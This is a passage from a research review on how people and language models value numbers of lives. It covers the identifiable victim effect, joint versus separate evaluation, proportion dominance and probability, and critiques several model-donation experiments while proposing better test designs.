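Models also rated their distress and empathy. In Raiyan's analysis, distress accounts for 27% of the effect of descriptions on donations and empathy for 6%, and the path through distress is stronger for one child than for eight. Raiyan compares this with human donors, whose distress predicts their donations. But the required answer format puts the donation before the ratings, so unless a model has reasoned beforehand, it chooses the amount first and may then write ratings that fit it.

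As with the famine, $5 pays for the same amount of treatment whether one child is ill or eight are. A better experiment would state how many children each dollar treats. If a dollar treats one child in one version and eight in the other, a model that takes the number of children into account should give at least as much in the second version, and more if it gave only part of its money in the first.

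### What tuning and reasoning did to the identifiable victim effect

Seven of the study's ten experiments compare a child described in detail with statistics about a large population. The two descriptions differ in number of people, detail and wording, so the gap in donations measures the identifiable victim effect and can't isolate how models respond to the number of people.

In the first of these experiments, the described child received an average of $4.06 and the statistical victims $3.79. Raiyan reports an effect of d = 0.223, about twice the human average of 0.10. But the appendix divides the same 3,726 answers by temperature and gives gaps of 30 cents and 12 cents. Combining these gives about 17 cents and a d of about 0.13, which is close to the human figure. Individual models differed much more than this:

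| Model | Described child | Statistics | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | $4.72 | $3.12 | $1.60 | 1.55 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | $4.36 | $3.18 | $1.18 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, base model | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 |
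| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 |

Raiyan concludes from the two Llama rows that instruction tuning amplifies the effect, since d rises from 0.47 to 1.38. But the gap in dollars grew by only 13 cents. d rose mostly because the answers became less spread out, with the implied spread falling from about $1.83 to $0.72. Tuning mostly made the model more consistent and more generous to both kinds of victim. Claude Opus 4.6 also has a narrow spread, so a gap of only five cents gives a d of −0.30.

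Each model's 50 answers per condition are also less informative than 50 independent answers would be. At a temperature of 0.7, the average gifts of all 13 models with complete data are exact multiples of 20 cents. Each average covers ten answers to each of five versions of the text, so the most likely explanation is that a model usually gave the same amount all ten times it read a version. Each condition effectively has about five observations per model. GPT-5.2 favoured the described child by 40 cents at a temperature of 0 and the statistical victims by $1 at 0.7, but with so few observations, this reversal may not hold for a new set of stories.

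The experiment on chain of thought holds up better, because the gaps in dollars changed too. It pooled all 16 models under four instructions:

| Reasoning before the answer | Described child | Statistics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 |
| Step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 |
| About the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 |
| About lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 |

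The step-by-step instruction more than doubled the gap between gifts to the child and gifts to the statistical victims, although it asked the model to consider how many people its gift could help and the most effective use of the money. Those considerations should have favoured the larger population. Raiyan suggests that each sympathetic sentence a model writes makes the next one more likely, but hasn't yet checked this against the models' written reasoning. Reasoning about lives saved per dollar removed the gap. Gifts to the statistical victims rose by 40 cents, and gifts to the child rose by 15.

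These instructions changed how the models reasoned but not the number of victims, so they don't show whether a model that calculates lives saved per dollar would give more to help three million children than to help ten.

### Why ratings hide magnitude

Many of Raiyan's experiments also asked how upsetting the situation was, on a scale from 1 to 5. One problem with such a scale is that it has a top score. A less obvious one is that its words don't stand for fixed amounts. For example, a big dog is smaller than a small house, because "big" means big for a dog.

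Chituc, Crockett and Scholl (2026), in *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime*, ran nine experiments on how much this distorts moral judgments. On labelled scales, people rated a humiliating prank as immoral as a war crime involving murder, or even more so. In a post about the paper, Chituc (2025) explains that people rate the war crime as worse than the prank only when they see both. Presumably, people who read about only one compare it with similar acts, the prank with other pranks and the war crime with other atrocities.

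Models' ratings of disasters could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model compares a story about one starving child with other stories about a single child, and in a separate chat compares a story about three million starving children with other famines. It might answer 5 both times, and a researcher would draw a flat curve even if the model valued every life equally. Changes in what people compare a case with might also help explain why people judge a crime less severe when it has more victims, as Cognition and Culture's *The scope-severity paradox* (2011) describes. But ratings can reflect magnitude when people have something to compare. Rottman and Young (2019) showed people small and large cases in pairs and found that their judgments of harm were highly sensitive to the amount of harm.

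Shifting scales also make it risky to compare one model's ratings with another's, or with people's. For example, women rate their anger higher than men do on labelled scales, but in *The El Greco Fallacy, this Time with Feeling* (Chituc and Scholl, 2025), the difference disappeared on a scale designed for comparing the intensity of feelings between groups. A rating of 4 out of 5 for a famine might likewise represent something quite different in one model than in another.

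Magnitude estimation, a method from research on the senses, avoids the problem by giving everybody the same benchmark. The researcher assigns a number to one case and asks the judge to rate the others relative to it, so a case that seems twice as bad gets twice the number, with no upper limit. With this method, people rated the war crime as far worse than the prank whether they saw one case or both. Using it instead of a labelled scale also led Chituc and colleagues to nearly the opposite conclusion from a recent study of moral luck, the tendency to blame people for outcomes they couldn't control.

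For lives, a prompt could set the value of saving one person at 100 and ask for the value of saving ten. A straight-line judge would answer 1,000, a square-root judge 316, and a judge using the points scale 200. If value is a power function, a single answer x gives the exponent:

α = log₁₀(x / 100)

The answer gives the size of the difference directly, so the researcher doesn't need the assumptions about noise that caused trouble with forced choices. But the method assumes that an answer of 200 means twice as much as an answer of 100, and people don't always use numbers so consistently. A language model can also multiply 100 by ten without considering lives at all, or because it was trained to treat lives equally when asked. Chituc and colleagues tested people, so the method still needs checking on models, for instance by comparing the exponent it gives with the one that the same model's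 choices imply.

### Putting a price on more lives

Money can also serve as a benchmark. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay to reduce a small risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. Researchers could ask a model how much it would pay for the same reduction, although its answer would depend on how it treats very small probabilities as well as on how it values a life.

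Most experiments on what models would pay concern goods other than lives. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, estimated prices from models' choices between travel options, without asking them to name an amount. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) had models vote on a tax for cleaner water at different prices. This design, taken from surveys of people, lets researchers work out the price at which half the votes are in favour. The table shows the estimated yearly payments in the simplest version, for a household earning $75,000.

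| Who votes | Local watershed | Full region |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | $316 | $300 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $2,066 |

Both models would pay about 27% more for the full region than for the local watershed, while people would pay about the same for either. Each model's increase is only about twice its standard error, so this is modest evidence that the models respond more to the size of the benefit than people do. The models would pay roughly four to seven times as much as people. Claude Haiku 4.5's votes in favor didn't reliably fall as the tax rose, so this method can't estimate how much it would pay. The method also couldn't estimate how much such a model would pay to save a life, however the question varied the number of people.

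The price itself can be very unstable. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured how much money models would accept for an inconvenience such as waiting. Switching the prompt from English to another language nearly always raised the amount, sometimes up to a hundredfold. A price per life taken from a single prompt would therefore be unreliable. The shape of the curve could still stay the same. If a change of language multiplies every price by the same amount, the ratio between the price of saving ten people and the price of saving a thousand does not change.

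A test of that ratio could ask the model to advise a health ministry with a large budget. One programme would save ten people, and another, presented in a separate chat, would save a thousand. The researcher would raise the cost of each until the model stopped recommending it. A model that values lives in proportion to their number would accept a cost 100 times as high for the second programme, while one that values them by the square root of their number would accept a cost 10 times as high. But governments publish official values for a statistical life, and a model may have read one and could multiply it by the number of people, which would produce a straight line. Researchers would need to compare that result with the model's choices when nobody mentions a cost per life, because a model that applies the formula when asked for a price may still ignore the number of people when it has $5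 to give.

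## Judging outcomes alone and side by side

Most of the donation experiments describe one group of victims per prompt, so a figure like "three million children" appears with no second figure to compare it with. People respond weakly to numbers under the same conditions, and Hsee's work on comparisons offers an explanation. He calls a feature easy to evaluate if people know enough about its usual range to tell whether a given value is good or bad. People can easily judge a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 because they know that 5 is the top, but few know how many programs a good programmer would have written in an obscure computer language, so they find it hard to judge someone who has written 70.

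*Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) describes an experiment in which people said how much they would pay two candidates for a programming job. One candidate had written 70 programs in the language the job used and had a grade average of 2.5, while the other had written ten and had an average of 4.9. People who saw only one candidate offered more to the one with the better grades.

A death toll, like the number of programs, is hard to judge on its own. Someone who reads that an earthquake killed 4,000 people knows this is terrible, but may not know whether it is a lot for an earthquake. Hsee's account predicts that people will mostly ignore the number when they read about one disaster, and use it when they read about two together.

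### Paying more for less ice cream

Hsee tested this with goods for which more is plainly better. In one study, students imagined buying ice cream on a beach. One vendor overfilled a 5-ounce cup with 7 ounces, and another underfilled a 10-ounce cup with 8 ounces. In another study, students priced a set of 24 intact dishes and a set of 40 that included the same 24, seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. The table shows the average price students would pay.

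| Option | Seen alone | Seen together |
|---|---|---|
| 7 oz of ice cream, overfilled cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| 8 oz of ice cream, underfilled cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| 24 dishes, all intact | $32.69 | $29.70 |
| 40 dishes, 31 intact | $23.25 | $32.03 |

Hsee calls the pattern in the middle column the less-is-better effect. Students who saw only one option judged it by features that were easy to evaluate, such as whether the cup was full. Those who saw both could compare the amounts, and they favored the better option.

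Seeing both options led people to correctly price the larger one higher, but not always in proportion to its size. The larger serving had 14% more ice cream and was priced 19% higher, which is close to proportional. The larger dinner set had 29% more intact dishes but was priced only 8% higher.

Knowing the range doesn't always help either. Hsee told some students that a friend had given them a $45 scarf from a shop that sold scarves for $5 to $50, and told others that the gift was a $55 coat from a shop that sold coats for $50 to $500. On a scale from 0 to 6, the students rated the scarf giver's generosity at 5.63 and the coat giver's at 5.00. They apparently judged each gift by its place in its own range. A model that scores aid proposals could make the same mistake if each proposal came with the usual results for its type. It might score a programme that saves 45 people, in a field where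 the best saves 50, above one that saves 55 in a field where the best saves 500.

### One sick child or seven

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, tested the comparison with real donations for sick children. They paid 185 students in Jerusalem 20 shekels each for another task, then invited them to donate towards an expensive drug. Some students read about one child, with a name, age and photograph, and others about seven children described in the same way. The drug cost the same in total for one child as for seven. The remaining students read about both, and could either divide their gift freely or give to only one side. The table shows average gifts in shekels.

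| Who receives the money | Seen alone | Seen together, free to divide | Seen together, must choose one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One child | 9.50 | 2.45 | 2.29 |
| Seven children | 5.60 | 3.04 | 5.29 |

The single child's advantage disappeared when students could give to both, and reversed when they had to choose. Of the 62 students who had to choose, 43 picked the group. The averages imply that these 43 gave about 7.6 shekels each and the 19 who picked the child gave about 7.5, so the reversal came from how many people picked the group, not from larger gifts. Of the 37 students who could divide their money and gave anything, 20 gave equal sums to one child and to seven. Comparing the two made these students notice the number, but they didn't give in proportion to it.

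The researchers removed the single child from the group photograph before showing the child and the group together. Otherwise, choosing the child would have meant saving one person instead of that same person and seven others. Experiments on models need the same precaution, since a model could pick the larger group only because it includes everyone in the smaller one.

The results in the first column of the table may not be reliable. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a companion experiment by Kogut and Ritov, this time with 2,003 Americans. They found no sign that identifying a single victim raised what people would give. This casts doubt on the single child's advantage when people see the child alone, but not on the finding that people who must choose between the child and the group mostly help the group.

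Having to pick one option also differs from rating options side by side. In *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021), 9,187 people across ten studies rated medical projects alone, rated them and allocated money side by side, or had to pick one. They preferred to help women over men only when they had to pick. Earlier work suggests that this is because people who rate two options as equally good tend to choose the one that is better on the feature they find most important, rather than choosing at random. A very small preference can therefore decide every choice. The preferences for women over men that Arctotherium found in models came from forced choices, so they could also be tie-breakers.

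### What counts as alone for a model

Researchers can have a model judge an outcome alone by presenting it by itself in a fresh chat. Putting two outcomes in one prompt makes the evaluation joint, whether the model rates both, divides money between them or picks one.

A conversation that contains the model's earlier answers mixes judging alone with judging side by side. The model judges the first outcome alone and the tenth with nine others in view, so the order of the questions determines which comparisons it can make. It can also see its own answers and may try to keep later ones consistent with them. For example, a model that gave $3 out of $5 for ten people can give more for a thousand, but one that gave the whole $5 can't.

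Even in a fresh chat, a model that reasons before it answers can bring in a comparison itself, such as the death toll of a famous earthquake. The prompt can also supply one, as when Raiyan described 100,000 children as enough to fill a football stadium.

Every forced choice is a joint evaluation. GPT-4o saw both numbers in the questions that produced Mazeika and colleagues' flat curves, so the lack of a comparison can't explain its weak response to numbers there. It could still explain Raiyan's donation results, where the model saw one group at a time. However, many of Mazeika and colleagues' pairs also differed in nationality, so GPT-4o could have chosen by something other than the number.

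When researchers show a model many outcomes together, the outcomes they choose can affect each score. Suppose the model gives the largest rescue in a list the top score of 50 and scores the rest in proportion. Saving 100 people gets 50 if no rescue in the list is larger, but 0.5 if the list includes a rescue of 10,000. The ratio between two scores from the same list is therefore more informative than either score alone.

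### GPT-3.5 and the workplace problem

An early test of a model in both modes appeared on an internet forum in 2023. The tester asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 what share of revenue a company should spend on a problem that made each affected employee lose the equivalent of one day of work a week. The tester varied the share of staff affected and asked for a quick range of percentages without reasoning.

With each question in a separate chat, the suggested spending stopped rising once the problem affected more than 25% of staff. It also hardly changed when the affected employees couldn't work at all instead of losing one day a week. Asking for reasoning didn't remove this insensitivity. When all the questions were in one chat, the suggested spending rose with the share of staff affected.

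Hsee's account doesn't fit the flat answers very well, because a percentage of staff is much easier to judge alone than a number of victims. People know that a percentage runs from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 may instead have given a stock answer about what companies spend on serious problems. The improvement in the single chat is also hard to interpret, because the author asked the questions in rising order. The model could have raised its answer each time by continuing the pattern, without weighing the problem. Asking in random order would have tested for this.

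The author called the test quick and rough. The separate questions were run through a spreadsheet tool and the single chat in a browser, so other settings may have differed. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current models. Still, the test is a clear early example of how much a model's response to numbers can depend on what else is in the chat.

### A named child beside a fund for millions

Raiyan's fourth experiment compared the two modes in 16 much newer models, with 3,903 usable answers. Some prompts described one child, some gave statistics about millions of hungry people, and some presented both. The models gave $2.94 of their $5 when shown only the child and $2.78 when shown only the statistics (d = 0.14). Raiyan reports that the effect shrank to d = 0.07 in joint evaluation and recommends showing competing cases side by side to reduce the bias.

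The d of 0.07 compares the $2.94 for the child alone with an average of $2.85 in the combined condition. It doesn't compare the child with the statistical victims when a model sees both. In the forced split of $5, models gave $2.47 to the child and $1.28 to a general fund, and kept $1.31.

The two joint averages therefore measure different things. The $2.47 is the child's share of a divided budget. The $2.85 seems to be a single donation by models that had read both descriptions, since it matches neither the child's share nor the $3.75 that the child and the fund received together. Raiyan's methods section defines the joint measure as the amount given to the identified child, which fits the $2.47. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The three parts of the split add up to $5.06. The paper attributes the excess to rounding, but rounding three averages to the nearest cent can add at most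 a cent or two.

The combined average of $2.85 may lie between the two separate averages only because it mixes answers from two temperatures. If each condition had the same number of answers, the combined average was about $2.71 at a temperature of 0, below both separate averages, and $2.90 at 0.7, above both. Raiyan instead takes the middle position of the $2.85 as a sign that comparison weakens the effect.

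The bias toward the child was larger when the money had to be split between the child and the statistical victims, which compares the two directly. Seen alone, the child received 16 cents more than the statistical victims. Side by side, the child received $1.19 more, nearly twice as much as they did. The statistical victims received 54% less in the split than when seen alone, and the child received 16% less. People seem to behave differently, since Erlandsson's participants didn't prefer saving fewer identified patients to saving more unidentified ones.

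This result still isn't evidence that models ignore numbers when they can compare them. The child and the fund differ in name, detail and wording as well as in the number of people. As in the famine experiment, $5 buys about the same amount of food either way, and the prompt told the models to answer as a person would.

### Changing only the number

To isolate the effect of comparison, a study needs two outcomes that differ only in the number of lives. Hsee and colleagues used such a pair in 2013, in a study of polar bears that Erlandsson describes. People would give no more to save 200 bears than to save 100 when they saw only one number, but almost twice as much for 200 when they saw both. Seeing both numbers therefore raised the exponent of the power function from about 0 to nearly 1.

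Nobody appears to have published the same kind of experiment on models and human lives. The closest is by Marks and Vollberg, who varied only sums of money. They found that a model's ratings were strongly curved when they showed it one sum at a time and almost proportional to the sums when they showed it a list.

Researchers could extend the health ministry test, which asks how much to pay to save ten people and to save a thousand, to compare judging outcomes alone with judging them side by side. They would present the two programmes in separate chats, then in one prompt, then one after the other in a single conversation, in both orders. If the model would pay the same for both in separate chats but a hundred times as much for the larger one in a single prompt, it can use the number but needs a comparison to do so. If it would pay nearly the same for both in every arrangement, the difficulty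 of judging a number on its own doesn't explain its weak response to the number of lives.

### Which answer counts as the valuation

Most advice resembles the separate chat, where the model judges one option at a time. People who ask a chatbot whether to support a famine appeal usually describe only that appeal, and software that scores grant proposals may send them one by one. Joint evaluation is more like a triage nurse deciding which of two patients to see first, or a donor choosing from a shortlist.

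Hsee discusses the same question for a company that wants to know which of two products is better. He argues that joint evaluation is more valid for judging the products' objective quality, while separate evaluation is more valid for predicting how much customers will enjoy them, because people rarely think about the product they didn't buy. Objective quality is the better standard for rescues, since being saved is worth the same to a thousand people whatever else the adviser has just read.

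The best candidate for a model's valuation of lives is therefore the set of amounts it gives when shown two outcomes that differ only in the number of people. Amounts are needed because a choice between lettered options would show only that the model prefers the larger number. The ratio between the amounts should also stay the same across different lists and answer formats. If it doesn't, the model may have no stable valuation to measure.

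A model that gives the same score to ten lives and a thousand in separate chats hasn't judged them equal, just as Hsee's students never knowingly chose less ice cream. But if an aid office scores proposals one at a time, those scores decide which programmes get money. The office could put the same reference case in every prompt, such as a programme that saves 100 people for a stated cost, and ask the model to score each proposal against it. Using a different reference for each type of programme would bring back the problem with the scarf and the coat, because each proposal would be judged only against its own kind.

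## Judging rescues by the share of a group saved

Proportion dominance means judging a rescue more by the share of people in danger who are saved than by the number saved. Suppose an aid programme can save 4,500 people in a refugee camp of 11,000, or 4,500 people in a camp of 250,000. The programme would save 41% of the smaller camp but only 1.8% of the larger one. Somebody who judges mainly by share will prefer to help the smaller camp, and may still prefer it if the programme saves fewer people there.

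Shares, like the grade averages in Hsee's hiring experiment, are easy to judge without a comparison. Suppose one airport-safety measure will save 150 lives and another will save 98% of 150 lives. The second saves only 147 people, but 98% sounds nearly perfect, while 150 has no obvious maximum. If each person reads about only one measure, the one that saves fewer lives could easily get more support.

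### Clean water for two camps

The refugee camp example comes from *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996). The researchers asked 54 students to imagine running a small developing country that could send clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera. The students rated each camp separately against a transport programme and an employment programme, on a scale from –6 (strongly preferring the other programme) to 6 (strongly preferring the refugees). The smaller camp averaged 0.45 and the larger one –0.20. When the researchers then asked the students to compare the camps directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 14% preferred the larger one, and 42% saw no difference.

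In a second experiment, 162 students judged whether to send a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 sick refugees alive each day. The plane would meet 45% of the need in a small camp and 2% in a large one. The students rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and would have sent the plane in 93% of cases, compared with 4.54 and 59% for large camps. When the plane had a 60% chance of working, which cut the expected number of lives saved from 1,500 to 900 a day, the average rating fell only from 5.67 to 5.33.

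The students could have had good reasons to avoid the large camp. Scarce water might start a riot there, or the people saved might catch cholera again. Both dangers should be greatest when almost nobody in the camp has clean water yet, but the students marked down the large camps just as much when 93% of the need was already met.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues explain their results by applying prospect theory's value curve to deaths. If the curve flattens as deaths rise, cutting a toll from 2,000 to 1,000 feels like a bigger improvement than cutting one from 99,000 to 98,000. On a square-root curve, the first cut is worth 13.1 points and the second 1.6. The curve also implies that lives saved late in a crisis count for more, because few people are still in danger. Consistent with this, the students rated the plane higher in camps that already had more clean water, at 5.73 against 5.27.

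That difference is too small for the curve to be the whole explanation. If every sick refugee without clean water would die, the square-root curve makes a plane sent late to a large camp about four times as valuable as one sent there early, and about three-quarters as valuable as one sent early to a small camp. But the students rated planes to large camps well below planes to small camps at both stages. They seem to have responded mainly to the share of the camp that the plane would help.

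### A formula with both number and share

A simple model lets value depend on both:

V = N^α × s^δ

N is the number of people saved, and s is the share saved, which is N divided by the number in danger. The exponent α has the same role as in the power function for lives, and δ sets how much the share matters. When δ = 0, the formula is the ordinary power function, and when α = 0, only the share matters. The table shows how three judges would value four rescues, with the value of saving 10 people out of 100 set to 1.

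| Rescue | Share saved | Only the number counts (α = 1, δ = 0) | Only the share counts (α = 0, δ = 1) | Both count equally (α = δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 1 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An experimenter who raises the number saved while keeping 100 people in danger compares only the top and bottom rows, where all three judges give the same answer. The judge who looks only at the share therefore appears perfectly sensitive to the number of lives. Varying the number saved and the size of the group independently adds the middle rows, where the judges' answers differ. *Proportion Dominance* (Bartels, 2006) describes a 1997 study by Baron that did this and found that both factors affected people's preferences.

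A third experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues allows an estimate of the two weights. They asked 165 students, playing the head of a medical charity, how many lives a treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. The diseases killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About 28% of the students gave the same number for each disease, with a median of only 100 lives. Another 65% required treatments to save more lives when the disease killed more people, with medians of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. If treatments that just deserve the money are equally valuable, the formula implies that N should grow in proportion to the number in danger raised to the power δ/(α + δ). This group's medians give a power of about 0.8, so the share had roughly four times the weight of the number.

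The same students then ranked three treatments that would save 10,000 people out of 15,000, 15,000 out of 160,000 and 20,000 out of 290,000. This time 60% ranked them by the number saved and only 16% by the share. Under the formula, anybody who gave the share four times the weight of the number would have ranked them by share, so the weight depends on the question. When the students had only the death toll, they seem to have based their answers on it, and many stopped doing so once they could see how many lives each treatment would save.

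### Victims who are a group of one

The share saved might also explain why identified victims attract so much help. A girl trapped in a well is one person out of one, while the children better preventive care would save are a few among millions. In *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) tested this explanation against three others: that identified victims are more vivid, that they are certain to die without help, and that the accident has already happened.

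In their first study, 127 people considered two traffic programmes that would each save 25 lives a year. One would end all 25 deaths at a road junction, and the other would prevent 25 of the 50,000 traffic deaths in the United States. Of the 86 people who rated the programmes separately, 51% rated the junction programme higher and 15% rated it lower. Of the 41 who saw them side by side, 51% chose the junction programme and 7% chose the national one. Describing the victim in more detail made no difference, and certainty mattered only when people rated the cases separately.

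A programme that eliminates every death at an intersection may seem more believable than one said to save exactly 25 people out of 50,000. The second study therefore described a single project, with barriers and a footbridge at an intersection in Pittsburgh where two pedestrians died each year. Each of the 114 respondents read that these were 2 of the 4 deaths at the intersection, 2 of 112 in the region, or 2 of 1,700 in the state. After adjusting for how high each person's ratings generally were, the average priority was 0.66, 0.19 and –0.25 respectively. The result is only borderline significant (p < 0.06), but differences between projects can't easily explain it, because all three descriptions are true of the same two deaths.

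The preregistered replication of the 2007 experiments with Rokia did not find that people gave much more to a named child than to victims of a famine. We would expect that difference if the share saved had a large effect on giving. The share may matter less for donations than for judgments about safety programmes, or readers may know that other children in Mali are hungry too and so not see Rokia as a group of one.

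### Who gives up lives for a larger share

Bartels gave 44 students ten problems in which the rescue that saved the larger share of a group saved fewer people. In one, an antibiotic could save 225 of 300 people exposed to anthrax in one city or 230 of 920 in another. When students saw one programme at a time, their support on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.88 for programmes that saved the larger share and 0.76 for the others. When they saw both, 48% of their ratings still favoured the larger share.

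This looks inconsistent with the 16% of students who ranked the charity's treatments by share, but choosing the larger share gives up only 5 lives out of 230 in the anthrax problem, compared with 10,000 out of 20,000 in the charity's. Under the formula, a student would choose to save the 225 people if δ were just over 2% of α, whereas ranking all three treatments by share requires a δ of at least 94% of α. A problem in which choosing the larger share saves only slightly fewer people can therefore reveal even a slight concern for the share, but it can't show that the share generally matters more than the number saved.

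Bartels also found that students who said they relied more on analysis than on intuition gave less weight to the share saved when they saw both programmes (r = –0.37). The share affected these students no less than the others when they saw one programme at a time. In his later studies, most participants agreed on reflection that people shouldn't maximise the share if that meant saving fewer lives.

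*Proportion dominance in valuing lives* (Mata, 2016) varied whether saving the larger share of a group meant saving fewer lives. In one scenario, a fire engine could save all 10 people in a small house or 10 of the 100 people in a big one. Across three scenarios of this kind, students chose the larger share 62% of the time. When the other option saved 11 people instead of 10, the figure fell to 35%. In a second study, 104 people recruited online chose the larger share 52% of the time when it saved fewer lives, and 92% of the time when it also saved more.

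People who chose the larger share even when that meant saving fewer answered faster and did slightly worse on trick reasoning questions (r = –0.26) and on a test of number skills (r = –0.20). They were also more likely to make the opposite mistake in a game, picking a tray with 9 winning balls out of 100 over one with 1 out of 10. Somebody who liked high proportions would avoid that mistake, so Mata concludes that these people fail to check their first impression. The correlations are modest, and number skills account for only 4% of the variation. Of the five problems in the second study where choosing the larger share saved fewer, only one was about human lives. The others were about songbirds, jobs, otters and fish, and the share of an animal population that survives may determine whether the population lasts.

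### When the share is a good reason

Slovic (2024) argues in *Valuing life* that it is profoundly incoherent to value a life highly when it is the only one at risk but less when many others are too. But the share of a group saved can provide information that the number saved does not.

A high share saved can be a sign of tractability, meaning how easily a problem can be solved. A programme that ends every death at a junction has evidently dealt with the cause, which is a good reason to trust its forecast. This argument no longer applies when an experimenter says that the number of lives saved is certain.

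Solving a problem completely can also bring extra benefits, such as stopping an infection from spreading. After a parasite in Milwaukee's water supply made many people ill in 1993, the city allocated $89 million to improvements that included raising the share of parasites its treatment plants removed from about 99% to 99.999%. This cuts the number of parasites that get through by a factor of a thousand, so the city's decision is not clear evidence of a bias, although Bartels presents the change as a small absolute improvement that people valued because it seemed complete.

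Another defence appeals to fairness. If 25 people will die in a town of 100, each resident faces a 25% risk, compared with 0.05% in a town of 50,000. Someone who thinks risks should be spread evenly has a reason to protect the small town first, even if both programmes save 25 lives. Fairness can also matter within a group. A rescuer who saves all 10 people in the small burning house doesn't have to choose which 10 of the 100 people in the big one will live. That seems a reasonable way to break a tie, but a weak reason to save 10 people when the rescuer could save 11.

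The fairness argument works only if the group is more than a way of describing the victims. Jenni and Loewenstein compare a disease that kills all of the 10% of people who are susceptible to it with one that kills 10% of a population where everyone is susceptible. If the susceptible people can't be identified in advance, there is no good reason to treat the two diseases differently. Jenni and Loewenstein suggest that policy should generally ignore the size of the group, except perhaps when geography or a sensitive demographic characteristic defines the group.

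### Evidence from language models

None of the language-model experiments discussed so far varies the share saved while keeping the number saved the same, so they don't directly test for proportion dominance. Raiyan's famine experiment comes closest, because the same $5 could help a smaller share of the hungry children as their number grew. If gifts were proportional to value and the number of children helped stayed the same, the 28% fall in the average gift would imply a δ of about 0.02, a very weak response. But the prompts never stated how many children a gift would help, so the fall may have had nothing to do with the share helped.

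Tests for cognitive biases offer more general evidence. Raiyan's review describes a study in which Echterhoff and colleagues tested models for anchoring, framing, status quo and group attribution biases, and found measurable biases in every model. It also describes a study by Schmidgall and colleagues in which medical models showed framing effects similar to known patterns of error among doctors. Describing the same two deaths as 2 of 4 or 2 of 1,700 is a change of framing, so these results make it plausible that models would respond to the share when they see one programme at a time. They don't show whether a model would give up lives for a larger share when it sees both numbers.

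Medical advice would be a good place to test whether a model judges rescues by the share saved. One drug might cut deaths from 2 to 1 per 1,000 patients, and another from 200 to 180. The first halves the risk but saves one person per 1,000, while the second lowers the risk by only 10% but saves twenty. A model that compares relative risks would recommend the first drug, and its answers could change depending on whether the prompt gave percentages or numbers of deaths.

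Researchers could use the anthrax problem to measure more precisely how much weight a model gives to the share saved. They would ask the model to choose between saving 225 people out of 300 and saving a larger number out of 920, and raise the larger number until the model switched to the second option. A judge who considers only the number would switch just above 225, one who weighs number and share equally at about 394, and one who considers only the share at 690. The switching point gives the relative weight of the share without assuming anything about the shape of the value curve's noise, though it doesn't give α itself. Repeating the test with 300 people saved out of 300 would show whether the model gives a complete rescue a bonus. Without such a bonus, a judge who weighs both equally would switch at about 525.

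## Combining the number of lives with the probability of harm

Rescue attempts can fail, and a plan that puts people in danger may end up hurting nobody. A decision-maker who wants to save as many people as possible on average has to multiply the number of lives at stake by the probability of saving or losing them. A decision-maker could instead consider the two separately, favoring any plan that would help many people and any plan that will probably work.

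Raising the chance of a successful rescue from 20% to 40% saves one more person on average if five people are in danger, and four more if twenty are. Of these two judges, the one who multiplies cares four times as much about the improvement when twenty people are in danger, while the other cares about it equally in both cases. An experiment therefore has to vary both the number and the probability to tell the judges apart.

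### One life for certain or a chance of saving several

Amitai Shenhav and Joshua Greene ran such an experiment at Harvard. According to Harvard Gazette's *Major moral decisions use general-purpose brain circuits to manage uncertainty* (2010), 34 people in a brain scanner made hypothetical choices between saving one life for certain and possibly saving several. The researchers varied the number of lives and the odds of success. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that also helps people value food and money, followed the risky option's "expected moral value", which combines the number of lives with the odds. Other regions followed the number and the probability separately.

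The scans suggest that people combine the two quantities, but they don't show how strongly each one affects a person's choices. Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, object that an option's expected value is the same for everybody. A 40% chance of saving four people has an expected value of 1.6 lives both for someone who takes it and for someone who prefers to save one person for certain. To explain why the two choose differently, a researcher has to fit a curve to each person's choices.

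Ugazio and colleagues asked 25 students in Zurich whether they would end a coma patient's life support so that the patient's organs could save between one and ten people. The patient had one of six criminal records, from none to that of a serial killer. Students were more willing to sacrifice the patient when more people would live, and their willingness also depended on the patient's record. The fitted values for lives and for money matched activity in different brain regions, which seems to conflict with Shenhav and Greene's result. But the students' choices involved no probabilities, and saving people required killing someone, so the two experiments may have measured different things.

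In Shenhav and Greene's gambles, failure saves nobody. Choices in all such gambles can show that a person is cautious, but not whether the caution comes from how they value the number of lives or how they weigh the probabilities.

### Two hundred saved or four hundred dead

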